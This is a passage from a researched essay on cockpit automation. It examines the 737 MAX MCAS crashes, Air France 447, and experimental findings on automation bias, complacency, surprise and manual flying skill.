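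Lion Air 610 began in the same way. The first officer asked an air traffic controller to confirm the aircraft's altitude and later its speed. It was sensible to look for another source, but a controller's altitude figure normally comes from the aircraft's own equipment. When the flaps were up, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds, the crew trimmed it up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. The crew trimmed up once more and then extended the flaps for almost two minutes. This protected the aircraft because MCAS could not act with the flaps out, but the crew had no reason to connect the flaps with the trim, and they retracted the flaps.

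Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The pilots countered it each time, undoing all or nearly all of the stabiliser movement until their last few corrections, which fell short. The stabiliser motor must still have had power, since the stabiliser kept moving. The aircraft hit the sea about 13 minutes after take-off.

### Ethiopian 302

On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane failed just after lift-off. Its reading jumped to 74.5° within three-quarters of a second, while the right vane read about 15°. The cause is in dispute, but MCAS received the same false angle whatever the cause. *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, from the French investigator BEA, cites tests and modelling by the sensor's manufacturer, which concluded that an object, most likely a bird, must have knocked off the vane. The Ethiopian investigator, EAIB, points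 to witnesses who found no bird remains near the runway and to electrical and flight control faults in the aircraft's earlier records, which a bird could not explain.

The captain was 29 and had 8,122 flying hours, 103 of them on the MAX. The first officer was 25 and had 361 hours in total. The captain's column began to shake, and his displays understated the airspeed and altitude. He engaged the autopilot on his third try, at about 1,000 feet above the ground. MCAS cannot act while the autopilot is on, but the false angle made the calculated minimum safe speed far higher than the aircraft's actual speed, so the autopilot lowered the nose to accelerate. The autopilot disconnected itself after 32 seconds. Four seconds later the flaps finished retracting, and MCAS started.

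The table shows the stabiliser's position from that moment. The times and positions come from EAIB, except the low point of 0.4 units, which is calculated from the rate of 0.27 units a second.

| Time since MCAS first acted | Event | Stabiliser afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | MCAS trims down for 9 seconds, from 4.6 units | 2.1 |
| 14 seconds | Captain trims up for about 2 seconds | 2.3 |
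| 22 seconds | MCAS trims down for about 7 seconds | about 0.4 |
| 28 seconds | Captain trims up for 9 seconds | 2.3 |
| 38 seconds | Crew sets the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 43 seconds | MCAS commands nose down, but the motor has no power | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 11 seconds | Power is back on; two brief trim-up inputs | 2.3 |
| 3 minutes 21 seconds | MCAS trims down for about 5 seconds | 1.0 |

The captain's second correction completely cancelled the second activation, but he had undone almost none of the first. About 11 more seconds on the trim switch would have returned the stabiliser to its position before MCAS acted. Instead, the first officer twice suggested using the cutout switches, and the captain agreed. This stopped MCAS but left the aircraft badly out of trim at 332 knots.

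For the next two and a half minutes the pilots held the nose up by pulling with an average force of 94 pounds (about 43 kilograms). The nose rose when both pulled and fell when only one did. The aircraft exceeded its 340-knot speed limit, and a warning clacker sounded until the end of the flight. About 70 seconds after setting the cutout switches, the captain asked whether the trim was working. The first officer said it was not and offered to try the hand wheel. The cockpit recorder picked up a click like that of the wheel's handle folding out. Five seconds later he reported that the wheel was not working either.

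The captain then asked for a course back to the airport. Shortly before the recording ended, he said that they were not getting enough pitch, and the crew switched the trim motor back on. With electric trim available again, they could have held the thumb switch until the load on the column eased, but the recorder shows only two brief inputs. MCAS activated five seconds after the second input. The nose went from half a degree above the horizon to nearly 8° below it in three and a half seconds, and more than 100 pounds of pull on the column could not raise it. When the recording stopped, 23 seconds after this activation began, the aircraft was pointing more than 40° down at 500 knots.

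### The ways of stopping it

On every 737 before the MAX, a pilot could stop an unwanted nose-down trim by pulling back on the column. A switch linked to the column cut off any trim command that opposed the pull. Boeing disabled this switch while MCAS was active, because MCAS had to be able to trim the nose down while the pilot was pulling up. Pilots instinctively pull back when the nose drops, and those with years on older 737s had reason to expect that this would still stop the trim.

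The MAX's two cutout switches looked much like those on the earlier 737 NG but worked differently. On the NG, one switch disconnected the electric trim that pilots controlled with thumb switches, and the other disconnected the automatic trim, so a crew could turn off the automatic trim and still use the thumb switches. On the MAX, either switch disconnected both. To stop MCAS with the cutout switches, a crew also had to lose the thumb switches and turn the trim wheel by hand.

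Boeing replied that its runaway stabiliser procedure had long required pilots to use both switches, so the new wiring matched what they were already supposed to do. This is fair as far as the procedure goes, since an NG crew that followed the checklist would also have been left with only the hand wheel. But a checklist cannot cover everything, and separate switches would have left a useful option for a crew that found the wheel too stiff. The Ethiopian crew needed electric trim without MCAS, and no combination of switches on the MAX could provide it.

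The hand wheel takes about 15 turns for each unit of trim, so returning the stabiliser from 2.3 to 4.6 units would have taken about 35 turns. The force needed to turn the wheel depends on the air pressing on the tail, which grows with the square of the airspeed. The first officer's display showed 267 knots when MCAS first acted and about 367 knots near the end of the period without electric trim. At the higher speed, the same tail angle produces about 1.9 times the force. The pilots also raised the elevators by pulling on their columns, which increased the load on the screw that moves the stabiliser. The BEA concluded that speed and insufficient trim together made the forces on both the column and the wheel unmanageable.

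The aircraft also had an alert for disagreement between the two vanes. Boeing intended it as standard equipment, but the FAA found that it worked only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. Ethiopian Airlines had not, so the alert never appeared on flight 302. It would have shown the pilots what was wrong with their instruments, but not that the same fault was moving the tail. The Lion Air crews would have had no way to make that connection.

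The pilots could not overrule MCAS because Boeing had left it out of their manuals. Indonesia's investigators found that nobody had told the Lion Air pilots how to respond quickly when the system malfunctioned, Euronews (2019) reported. On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive. In it, the agency described the repeated nose-down trim that a false angle of attack could cause, told crews to use the runaway stabiliser procedure, and stressed that the cutout switches should stay off for the rest of the flight.

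The Ethiopian crew should have known more than the Lion Air crews. The first officer suggested the cutout switches 35 seconds after MCAS first acted, which is consistent with his having seen the directive's advice, but the crew later went against that advice by restoring power. Ethiopian Airlines had sent out the new information only through Logipad, an electronic document system. The BEA objected that this gave the airline no way to check whether its pilots had read or understood it.

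### What Boeing assumed about pilots

Boeing had considered that MCAS might act when it should not. Its safety analysis classified this hazard as "major", the second of four levels, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major failure may reduce control or add to the crew's workload. The category determines how strict the requirements are for the equipment, procedures and training.

The rating depended on how quickly and how well pilots would respond. The NTSB lists four of Boeing's assumptions:

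- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counter it by moving the controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- This would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- Pilots would act immediately to remove any extra load on the column, by trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
- Trained crews would follow the procedures they had memorised for the failure.

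Boeing used the same assumptions about pilot response for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. In its guide to flight testing, the FAA told manufacturers to assume that a pilot would take "immediate action" to relieve heavy control forces, so that such forces would not last for any significant time, but on the Ethiopian flight they lasted more than three minutes.

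Boeing checked its rating with pilots in an engineering simulator. The test moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots felt the column get heavier and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. The test did not include a faulty vane, so it left out the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts. Boeing told the NTSB that it had focused on the pilots' response to the stabiliser's movement, whatever the cause.

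Testing the stabiliser movement alone left out the other problems that the underlying fault would cause, although in principle such a test should cover every fault that moves the stabiliser in the same way. On each of the three real flights, a single faulty vane produced a stall warning that kept the captain's control column shaking, disagreeing airspeeds, disagreeing altitudes and an unwanted trim movement. Most of these had their own procedure, so the pilots first had to work out which problem mattered most, while the simulator pilots had only one to deal with.

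Boeing also concluded that pilots would identify a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway stabiliser. But MCAS did not move the stabiliser continuously. It stopped whenever the pilot trimmed, so a pilot could easily think the trimming had solved the problem, until MCAS started again five seconds later. A turning trim wheel was not a clear sign of trouble either, because another automatic function, the speed trim system, also turns it during normal manual flight.

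A third conclusion was that pilots could return the aircraft to level flight with the control column alone. This was roughly true after one activation, when the Ethiopian captain kept the aircraft almost level by pulling with about 90 pounds of force. The FAA later found that several activations could put the stabiliser so far out of trim that the elevators alone could not counter it. According to the NTSB, Boeing's assessment tested a stabiliser movement to MCAS's maximum authority, the most it could move the stabiliser in one activation, but MCAS could reset and move it by that much repeatedly.

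The NTSB found that the crews on all three flights, including the one that landed, did not respond as Boeing had assumed. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure might produce when they predict how pilots will react, and that the FAA develop better ways to test such predictions. In 2002, a joint FAA and industry study had already found that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing methods for judging it were not very satisfactory.

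Boeing later changed MCAS so that it activates only when the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never trims further than a pilot can overcome with the control column.

### The dispute over the crews

Ethiopia's investigators attributed the crash to repeated nose-down commands from MCAS and blamed only Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The American and French investigators agreed about Boeing's role but thought the crew's errors had also contributed. The French agency, the BEA, complained that Ethiopia had not properly attached the agency's comments to the final report, and that the published cockpit transcript left out passages showing the first officer's difficulties.

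Much of the criticism from France's BEA concerns the 76 seconds between the vane's failure and the first MCAS command. When the stick shaker goes off, pilots are supposed to disengage the autopilot and autothrottle and lower the nose. The crew only lowered the nose. The BEA calculated that a message about disagreeing airspeeds appeared on both pilots' displays five seconds after the shaker started. The first steps on the checklist for that message are also to disengage the autopilot and autothrottle, and the next are to set the nose at 10° and the engines at 80 per cent. Neither pilot mentioned the message, and the BEA thinks they probably never saw it. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot.

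The objection about thrust is the strongest. The engines stayed at about 94 per cent, their take-off setting, for most of the flight. Less thrust would have kept the speed down, which would have reduced the force needed on the column and the wheel. Both pilots remarked on the speed when the overspeed warning sounded, but neither reduced the thrust.

Leaving the engines at take-off power was a harmful mistake, but an easy one to make. The false reading had prevented the autothrottle from reducing power after take-off, and the only sign was that one small label on the display did not change. The captain also had contradictory warnings. His column was shaking and his speed display showed that he was dangerously slow, while the clacker was sounding because the aircraft was too fast. Reducing thrust also tends to lower the nose of an aircraft with engines below the wings, which the two pilots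 may have wanted to avoid as they struggled to hold it up.

The BEA notes that crews in Boeing's engineering simulator found it instinctive to keep pressing the trim switch until the column felt light again. The captain's first correction lasted two seconds. The comparison is somewhat unfair to him, because crews who fly a simulation of a known accident are not surprised by it. Still, the numbers in the table support the BEA, because he stopped trimming too early both times and the aircraft never regained the trim it lost when MCAS first activated.

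The BEA also describes poor communication between the two pilots and says the first officer seemed overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started. But he proposed using the cutout switches, which was the most effective action either pilot took.

Indonesian investigators reached a more mixed verdict on Lion Air 610, blaming a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems, according to Euronews. They found that the crew could not manage the alerts, the repeated MCAS activations and the radio calls, which is one of the contributing factors reproduced by the Aviation Safety Network. They attributed this partly to the difficulty of the situation and partly to weaknesses in manual flying, checklist use and communication that had already appeared in the pilots' training.

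The design of MCAS and the crews' flying can both help explain the crashes. Without MCAS, the false readings would have left both crews with a shaking control column and some wrong instruments, but they could still have controlled the aircraft. Even with MCAS active, better flying might have saved either aircraft. But an airliner has to be safe with the range of pilots who will fly it, including a first officer in his third month on the job, and the NTSB cites a general view among experts that a design should limit the consequences of human error.

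The Lion Air crew that landed is the best evidence that pilots could overrule MCAS. They did so using an existing checklist, without knowing that the system existed. Their flight is weaker evidence that the other crews should have managed it too. They went through several activations before they used the cutout switches, so they reacted more slowly than Boeing's safety analysis assumed. They also had help from a third pilot travelling in the cockpit. Because they had trimmed the nose back up after each activation, they had less left to correct with the hand wheel. The Ethiopian crew used the switches after only two activations, but the stabiliser was still far from where it needed to be.

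Both crews also switched the power to the stabilizer trim motor back on. On the first Lion Air flight, MCAS returned almost at once and the captain cut the power again. The Ethiopian plane crashed 23 seconds after MCAS returned.

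## Why do trained people miss or accept a machine's error?

The Ethiopian and XL crews seem to have missed display messages that could have warned them. After an accident, investigators often cannot tell whether a pilot failed to look, believed a false display, misunderstood what the automation was doing, or was too surprised to work out what was happening. Experimenters have a better chance of separating these causes because they can put many people in the same situation and change one thing at a time.

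### Checking a steady machine less

Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real reliability warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that it affects performance. Forty people worked at a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target by hand, managed the fuel, and had to catch any malfunctions that an automatic routine missed. For some people, the routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, while for others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant share were substantially worse at detecting the routine's failures than people with the alternating share.

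When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automated routine was, which qualifies Bainbridge's point about vigilance. When they had three tasks, they seem to have given their attention to the two that needed it. The third pilot on the first Lion Air flight may have been useful because he had no flying duties.

"Complacency" may not be a fair word for checking automation less often. Somebody with three tasks has to neglect one at times, and it makes sense to neglect the one that is going well. To show that people checked too little, an experimenter would have to work out how much checking was right, weighing the harm from a missed failure against the harm from neglecting everything else.

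In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 students. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched four gauges, and pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half of them also had an automatic aid that displayed a message when something needed a response, but the aid failed to report six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it, who faced the same events, missed an average of only 0.18.

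Psychologists call it an omission error when a person does nothing because the machine gave no alert. The students relied on the aid even though the experimenters had warned them that it was fallible. They thought it missed about 19 per cent of events, three times the true figure, so an exaggerated belief in the aid does not explain their errors. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors.

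### Following a false alert

Skitka's aid also displayed six instructions that contradicted the gauges or the map. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right, but they followed an average of 3.92 of the six instructions. Only one student followed none, and 23 per cent followed all six. Acting on a machine's wrong output is called a commission error. Both kinds of error count as automation bias.

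Airline pilots have also acted on a false alarm after being told how to check it. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. The experimenters programmed the alerting system to falsely announce an engine fire. Before the flight, they reminded the pilots that five other indicators would show a real fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down an engine anyway.

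The article suggests that self-doubt may explain this better than trust in the computer. A pilot who has not been following the engines closely may assume he has missed something. A fire also makes delay dangerous, so pilots have good reason to act quickly, although a glance at another indicator takes little time.

Pilots may also believe they checked when they did not. In a 1998 experiment with false and missing alerts, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were likely to "remember" cues they would have expected to see but that were not there. A surviving crew may therefore sincerely give investigators a wrong account of what they saw.

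If every error counts the same, the aid in Skitka's experiment did more good than harm. Students with the aid handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, against 83.7 for those without it. They gained 11.2 events where the aid was right and lost 6.2 where it was wrong. The aid would therefore do more harm than good if errors on events where it was wrong were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as errors on events where it was right (11.2 divided by 6.2). In a cockpit, shutting down a healthy engine could easily be more harmful than that, but so could missing a real fire that the aid would have caught.

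### Losing track of the mode

A pilot can check the automation often, distrust it, and still be wrong about what it will do next. Automated flight systems have many modes, which are settings that determine how the system responds to a given input or measurement. On the Turkish Airlines flight, the autothrottle and the autopilot were in modes meant for different stages of the landing. Mode confusion means acting as if the system were in a mode other than its actual one.

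In *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II* (1994), Sarter and Woods tested 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 737-300 simulator. They designed the flight to probe what the pilots knew about the flight management system, the computer that plans the route and guides the autopilot along it. The pilots generally coped with routine tasks. Most of their difficulties came from losing track of which modes were active and from not fully understanding how the system worked. These problems mattered most in unusual situations with little time.

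More frequent checking would not have solved this, because a pilot can read a mode label correctly without knowing what the mode will do when the aircraft reaches a certain height or speed. *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman, Groen and colleagues, 2017) cites a survey of Dutch pilots as evidence that automation surprises are quite frequent in airline flying but rarely have consequences. Crews normally notice the odd behaviour, select another mode and carry on. The Turkish crew had little time to do so while flying an approach.

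### Surprise

Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise from startle. Startle is a bodily reaction to something sudden, intense or threatening, such as a loud bang. Surprise is a mismatch between what a person expected and what he perceives, and it can build up slowly without fright. A surprised pilot has to abandon one explanation of what is happening and find another before he can choose the right procedure, and stress makes this harder.

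To measure the effect of surprise, experimenters put 20 airline pilots, who averaged about 7,000 flying hours, through the same simulated stall twice. The pilots first practised recovering from eight upsets, four of them stalls, and repeated the last one until they did it well. In each test run, the simulator then added a tailwind that cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds, and trimmed the nose up. The pilots knew a stall was coming on one run, but on the other they thought the experiment had moved on to sensory illusions. Just before the unexpected stall, the experimenters asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles, which drew their eyes away from the instruments.

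When they expected the stall, 16 of the 20 pilots began correctly by pushing the nose down without large roll or rudder inputs at the same time. Only six did so when they did not expect it. The pilots' average time to first response rose from 2.0 to 4.1 seconds. No pilot did better when surprised on the four parts of the recovery that the experimenters scored.

The sickness scale explains some of this. A pilot who is looking at it cannot see the airspeed fall, and a late response gives a wing more time to drop, which prompts the roll input that the scoring penalised. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of surprise and distraction, which often occur together in real flying. All the pilots recovered, and they lost only about 190 feet more height in the unexpected stall. They also did not report significantly more anxiety, so fear probably was not the main cause.

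These pilots had practised stalls in the same session. The simulated aircraft was also really stalling, so the stick shaker was a reliable guide to what they should do, whereas the MAX crews' stall warning was false.

### How much the machine does

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on how people perform as a machine takes over more of a task. While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it, and their workload also seemed to fall, though the evidence for that was less clear. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and were less aware of the situation. This harm was most likely when automation went from helping people interpret information to choosing an action for them.

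This trade-off may be weaker in skilled work. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, did not find the trade-off among professional operators in a realistic simulation of a nuclear power plant. Such operators know the process well and have many other indications to go by, while a student in a laboratory experiment may have only the gauges and the aid.

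### Advice about targets

Software that recommends whether to treat an aircraft as friendly or hostile comes close to choosing an action. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries respond to such advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to classify a partly hidden aircraft by its shape. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The experimenters made the recommendations right or wrong at random.

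People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the estimated rate varied with people's background in AI, meaning their knowledge, familiarity and experience. It was 20 per cent for those with the least background, peaked at 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

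The curve fits that idea, but it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. The participants also did little better than chance in five practice rounds with no time limit, averaging 2.65 correct answers when guessing would give 2.5. People who are guessing have nothing to lose by taking advice, so a change of answer is weak evidence of bias.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a stronger effect. In a simulation, participants had to tell enemy combatants from civilians and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants usually reversed their decisions, and their accuracy fell substantially. They trusted a more humanlike robot modestly more, but whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference.

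The 23 per cent figure is closer to "most cases" than it looks, because random advice on a choice between two answers contradicts a person's first answer only about half the time. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the advice supported, Horowitz and Kahn's participants changed their answer in roughly 46 per cent of the cases where the advice contradicted it.

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. The cadets changed their answer in 14 per cent of rounds with advice, against 23 per cent for the civilians. The cadets changed their answer nearly twice as often when the experimenters described the source as extensively tested as when they described it as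 still in testing. The description made little difference to the civilians. Whether the source was an AI or a human made no significant difference in either group.

Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better matched to the evidence, and suggest that their training may be the reason, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets' sensitivity to testing supports the conclusion about trust, but their lower rate of switching does not, because they were also much better at the task, with 77 per cent correct in practice against the civilians' 52 per cent. When two independent sources disagree about which of two answers is right, and neither answer is likelier beforehand, it makes sense to follow the more accurate source. A cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time should therefore switch only if the adviser is more accurate than that, whereas an adviser needs to beat only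 52 per cent to be worth following for a civilian with that accuracy. The cadets would switch less often even if they were just as prone to automation bias as the civilians.

The groups also took the survey at different times, the civilians in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part. Cadets also have little experience of command, and nobody's life depended on their answers.

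People may be warier of a machine's advice on ethics than on factual questions such as the shape of a wing. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study from November 2025, compared robot and human advisers in ethical military decisions. Participants often doubted that a computer could understand morality, and none of those advised by the robot reported following it blindly. But these are participants' own accounts of their reasons, and the pilots who remembered cues that were not there would probably also have denied following the computer blindly.

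### Rejecting correct advice

A person who ignores a machine that is right makes the opposite error. Researchers who study computer advice call this algorithm aversion, and with alarms it often happens because too many of them are false. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes an experiment in which student pilots responded to alerts about nearby aircraft while doing a task like flying. As the share of false alerts rose, the students complied with fewer alerts and got better at the flying task, because ignoring alerts left them more attention for it.

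False alarms can outnumber true ones even when the equipment is good. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, and an alarm sounds on every flight with the fault and on one in 100 flights without it. Over 10,000 flights, crews will hear about 100 false alarms and one true one. If they ignore every alarm, they will be right about 99 per cent of the alarms but miss the only fault.

A designer can make an alarm less sensitive, which reduces false alarms but also means it misses more real faults. Crews who have learned to rely on the alarm may then make more omission errors. So advice to trust a machine either more or less can't be right in general. A crew needs to know which outputs are usually wrong and have other evidence for telling a true alarm from a false one.

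### From students to crews

Most of these experiments used students or members of the public, who sat at a screen for about an hour and risked nothing, so their error rates can't be used to predict how often an airline crew will make the same error. The engine fire trial is better evidence because its participants were pilots in a familiar cockpit, and nearly all of them made the error.

The automated aids in laboratory experiments also fail far more often than aircraft do. Skitka's aid went wrong 12 times in 67 minutes, and the students still relied on it. The flaw behind the Qantas accident was so rare that most airline crews will never encounter one like it. A crew that has never seen the automation fail has less reason to check it than those students had, so the experiments may understate the problem in this respect.

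Airliners have at least two pilots. Skitka tested whether a second person helps by having 144 students work alone or in pairs. The pairs made about as many omission and commission errors as those working alone. They were at a disadvantage compared with a real crew, because they had only a few minutes' practice and no established way of dividing the work. The second student also had to do 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. In Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, people monitored well when they had no other task, so a second pilot may be a better check if the crew agree that one of them will do little except watch.

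### What training and accountability change

In the same experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Some students learned only that they could check the aid's instructions, while others learned that they had to. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. That group followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 among students who learned only that they could check. Ordering students to check made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. None of the remedies reduced omission errors, perhaps because nothing reminds people of their training when the aid is silent.

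Mosier and colleagues made some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, did check the automation more and make fewer errors, though the researchers found this only when they went back over the data. A sense of responsibility may make pilots check more, or careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. Either way, the study gives an airline or an army little reason to think that threatening people with blame will make them monitor better.

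The most promising remedy for surprise is to make training less predictable. Landman (2018) had 20 airline pilots practise engine and rudder failures for about half an hour in a simulated light aircraft with two propellers. Ten knew what would fail and met the same failure several times in a row. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the type of failure, its timing and the wind kept changing. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

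The pilots then flew a scenario that none of them had practised. The right engine lost most of its power on take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied training landed on the runway. Only two of the ten with predictable training did, and four of the other eight lost control in the air. This is a large difference for such small groups. The test came soon after the training, so it does not show how long the benefit lasts.

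Landman also gave the pilots a false instrument. From take-off, the displayed airspeed fell another knot below the true airspeed every second. The pilots could have detected this from the angle of the nose, the rate of climb, the speed over the ground or the feel of the controls. Those with varied training took an average of 118 seconds to name the fault, and those with predictable training took 136. The difference was not significant, and the varied training had covered engines and rudders but not false instruments. One pilot never identified the fault. After two minutes, the display would have been 120 knots too low in an aircraft they were meant to fly at 130.

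## Can pilots still fly when the automation gives up?

The false airspeed in Landman's experiment developed gradually, but on Air France flight 447 the displayed airspeed dropped sharply within a few seconds and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, cruising at 35,000 feet at night and in cloud. The captain had gone to rest about eight minutes before the disconnection, leaving two co-pilots at the controls.

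### Air France 447

Pitot tubes have heaters, but ice crystals can enter a tube faster than the heater melts them. The pressure in the tube then drops, and the computers calculate a lower airspeed from it. The blockage usually clears within a minute or two. BEA's *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) concludes that ice crystals probably blocked the tubes on flight 447.

When the measured speeds became inconsistent, the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls dropped to alternate law. In that mode, the pilots still had a stall warning but no longer had stall protection.

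The aircraft rolled to the right. The co-pilot in the right-hand seat took over and moved his sidestick left and back. He raised the nose to 11°, and the aircraft climbed at up to 7,000 feet a minute, losing speed. The other co-pilot noticed the climb and told him several times to descend, and he lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, at about 37,500 feet, the stall warning began to sound continuously. The co-pilot selected full thrust and pulled the nose up again. Over the next minute, the automatic trim moved the horizontal tail far in the nose-up direction, as it had on the XL Airways flight. When the captain came back, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was at 35,000 feet and falling at 10,000 feet a minute, with an angle of attack above 40°. None of the three pilots said it was stalling. The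 aircraft hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

The false airspeed also interfered with the stall warning. Its threshold, like that of the stall protection, is lower at high speed. In the first 15 seconds, false low speeds probably raised the threshold to about 10° and cut off warnings that should have sounded for longer. Later, during the stall, the measured speeds fell below 60 knots. At such speeds the computers reject the angle-of-attack readings, because too little air flows past the vanes to align them properly. The warning depends on those readings, so it stopped while the aircraft was deeply stalled. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning returned. At least twice, he then pulled back and the warning stopped again.

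A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose made things worse. But this explains only the later part of the accident. The warning had already sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the BEA doubted that even a very determined crew could have recovered after it stopped.

### Full control of the aircraft

The MAX crews had to counteract a computer that kept moving the tail, but on flight 447 the control surfaces followed the pilots' inputs throughout. Investigators simulated the first 50 seconds or so with nobody touching the sidestick. The aircraft slowly rolled, but its pitch and altitude changed little, so it needed little more than small corrections to keep the wings level.

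It is uncertain why the co-pilot pulled back. The computers use the measured speed to correct the altitude reading, so the false speed made his display show a loss of about 330 feet. He may have been trying to regain that height. Surprise, which worsened the stall recoveries of the pilots in Landman's study, could explain why the co-pilot's first movements were so large, but not why he kept the nose up. He may later have believed that the aircraft was flying too fast. He said he had the impression they "have speed", and he pulled the thrust back to idle.

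The automation had not shut off completely either. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to point the nose, vanished and reappeared several times. When the continuous stall warning began, the bars were directing a climb of 1,400 feet a minute. Crews are supposed to switch the flight director off as part of the procedure for unreliable airspeed, but neither co-pilot called for that procedure.

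Automation probably had not worn away the co-pilots' skill at hand-flying at high altitude, because they had never had much chance to learn it. The BEA found that neither had trained in it, although the co-pilot flying had 2,936 hours, including 61 hours and one landing in the previous 30 days. They had practised stalls at around 10,000 feet, in exercises where they knew a stall was coming. In cruise, an increase of about 1.5° in the angle of attack is enough to set off the stall warning, and large stick movements that would be harmless lower down can cause that increase at once.

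### Other crews with the same fault

The BEA also examined 13 earlier flights on which Airbus A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them, and the false speeds lasted up to three minutes and 20 seconds. Every crew kept the aircraft within its safe limits. Apart from five deliberate descents after stall warnings, the aircraft stayed within about 1,000 feet of their altitude.

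These crews succeeded without following the prescribed procedure for unreliable airspeed. Pilots have to memorise its first steps, which are to disconnect the automatic systems and set a known nose angle and thrust. The investigators found no sign that any of the 13 crews had done this, and four crews did not recognise the problem as unreliable airspeed. Most crews held the nose roughly where it had been, or descended a little, and waited.

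A flight by the Brazilian airline TAM in November 2003 came closer to the Air France accident. After at least two pitot tubes iced up at 36,000 feet, both pilots pulled back on the stick, one of them all the way. The stall warning sounded several times and the angle of attack reached 10°. But the pilots pushed the nose down hard each time it sounded. This rough flying was enough to keep control, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet in four minutes.

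### Accuracy by hand

Researchers have tested whether skill has declined by having working airline pilots fly simulators without the automation. Most of these tests use an instrument landing system, whose radio beams mark the path down to the runway. A pointer shows how far the aircraft has strayed from the beam, and the pilot has to keep the pointer centred.

Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fares airline. They flew an approach on one engine in a shifting crosswind, without autopilot, autothrottle or flight director, and then had to climb away because of low cloud. An examiner rated 78 per cent as good and 22 per cent as tolerable, meaning safe but not an example for others to follow. All had just completed their annual licence check in the simulator, so they were probably sharper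 than on an ordinary working day.

Pilots who had hand-flown more approaches in the past month held a steadier airspeed. The correlation was 0.44, so recent practice accounted for roughly a fifth of the differences between pilots in how steadily they held airspeed. Total flying hours did not predict any measure of how well the pilots flew.

Ebbatson compared each kind of experience with about 74 measures of flying. At the usual threshold, about four of these would look significant by chance alone. Recent practice gave 12 significant results, which is reasonable evidence of a link. Lifetime hours in less automated aircraft gave six, which is weak evidence because it is close to what chance would produce. Even the link with recent practice doesn't show that practice improves flying, because pilots who fly well by hand may choose to do it more often.

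Ebbatson's airline flew short routes. Long-haul pilots get less practice because one flight can fill a working day and three or four pilots share its single landing. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers. They picked nearly all of them at random, because confident pilots are more likely to volunteer. The captains had about 15,000 hours each but had made only 3.4 landings in the past 30 days. The first officers had about 3,400 hours and 16.6 landings.

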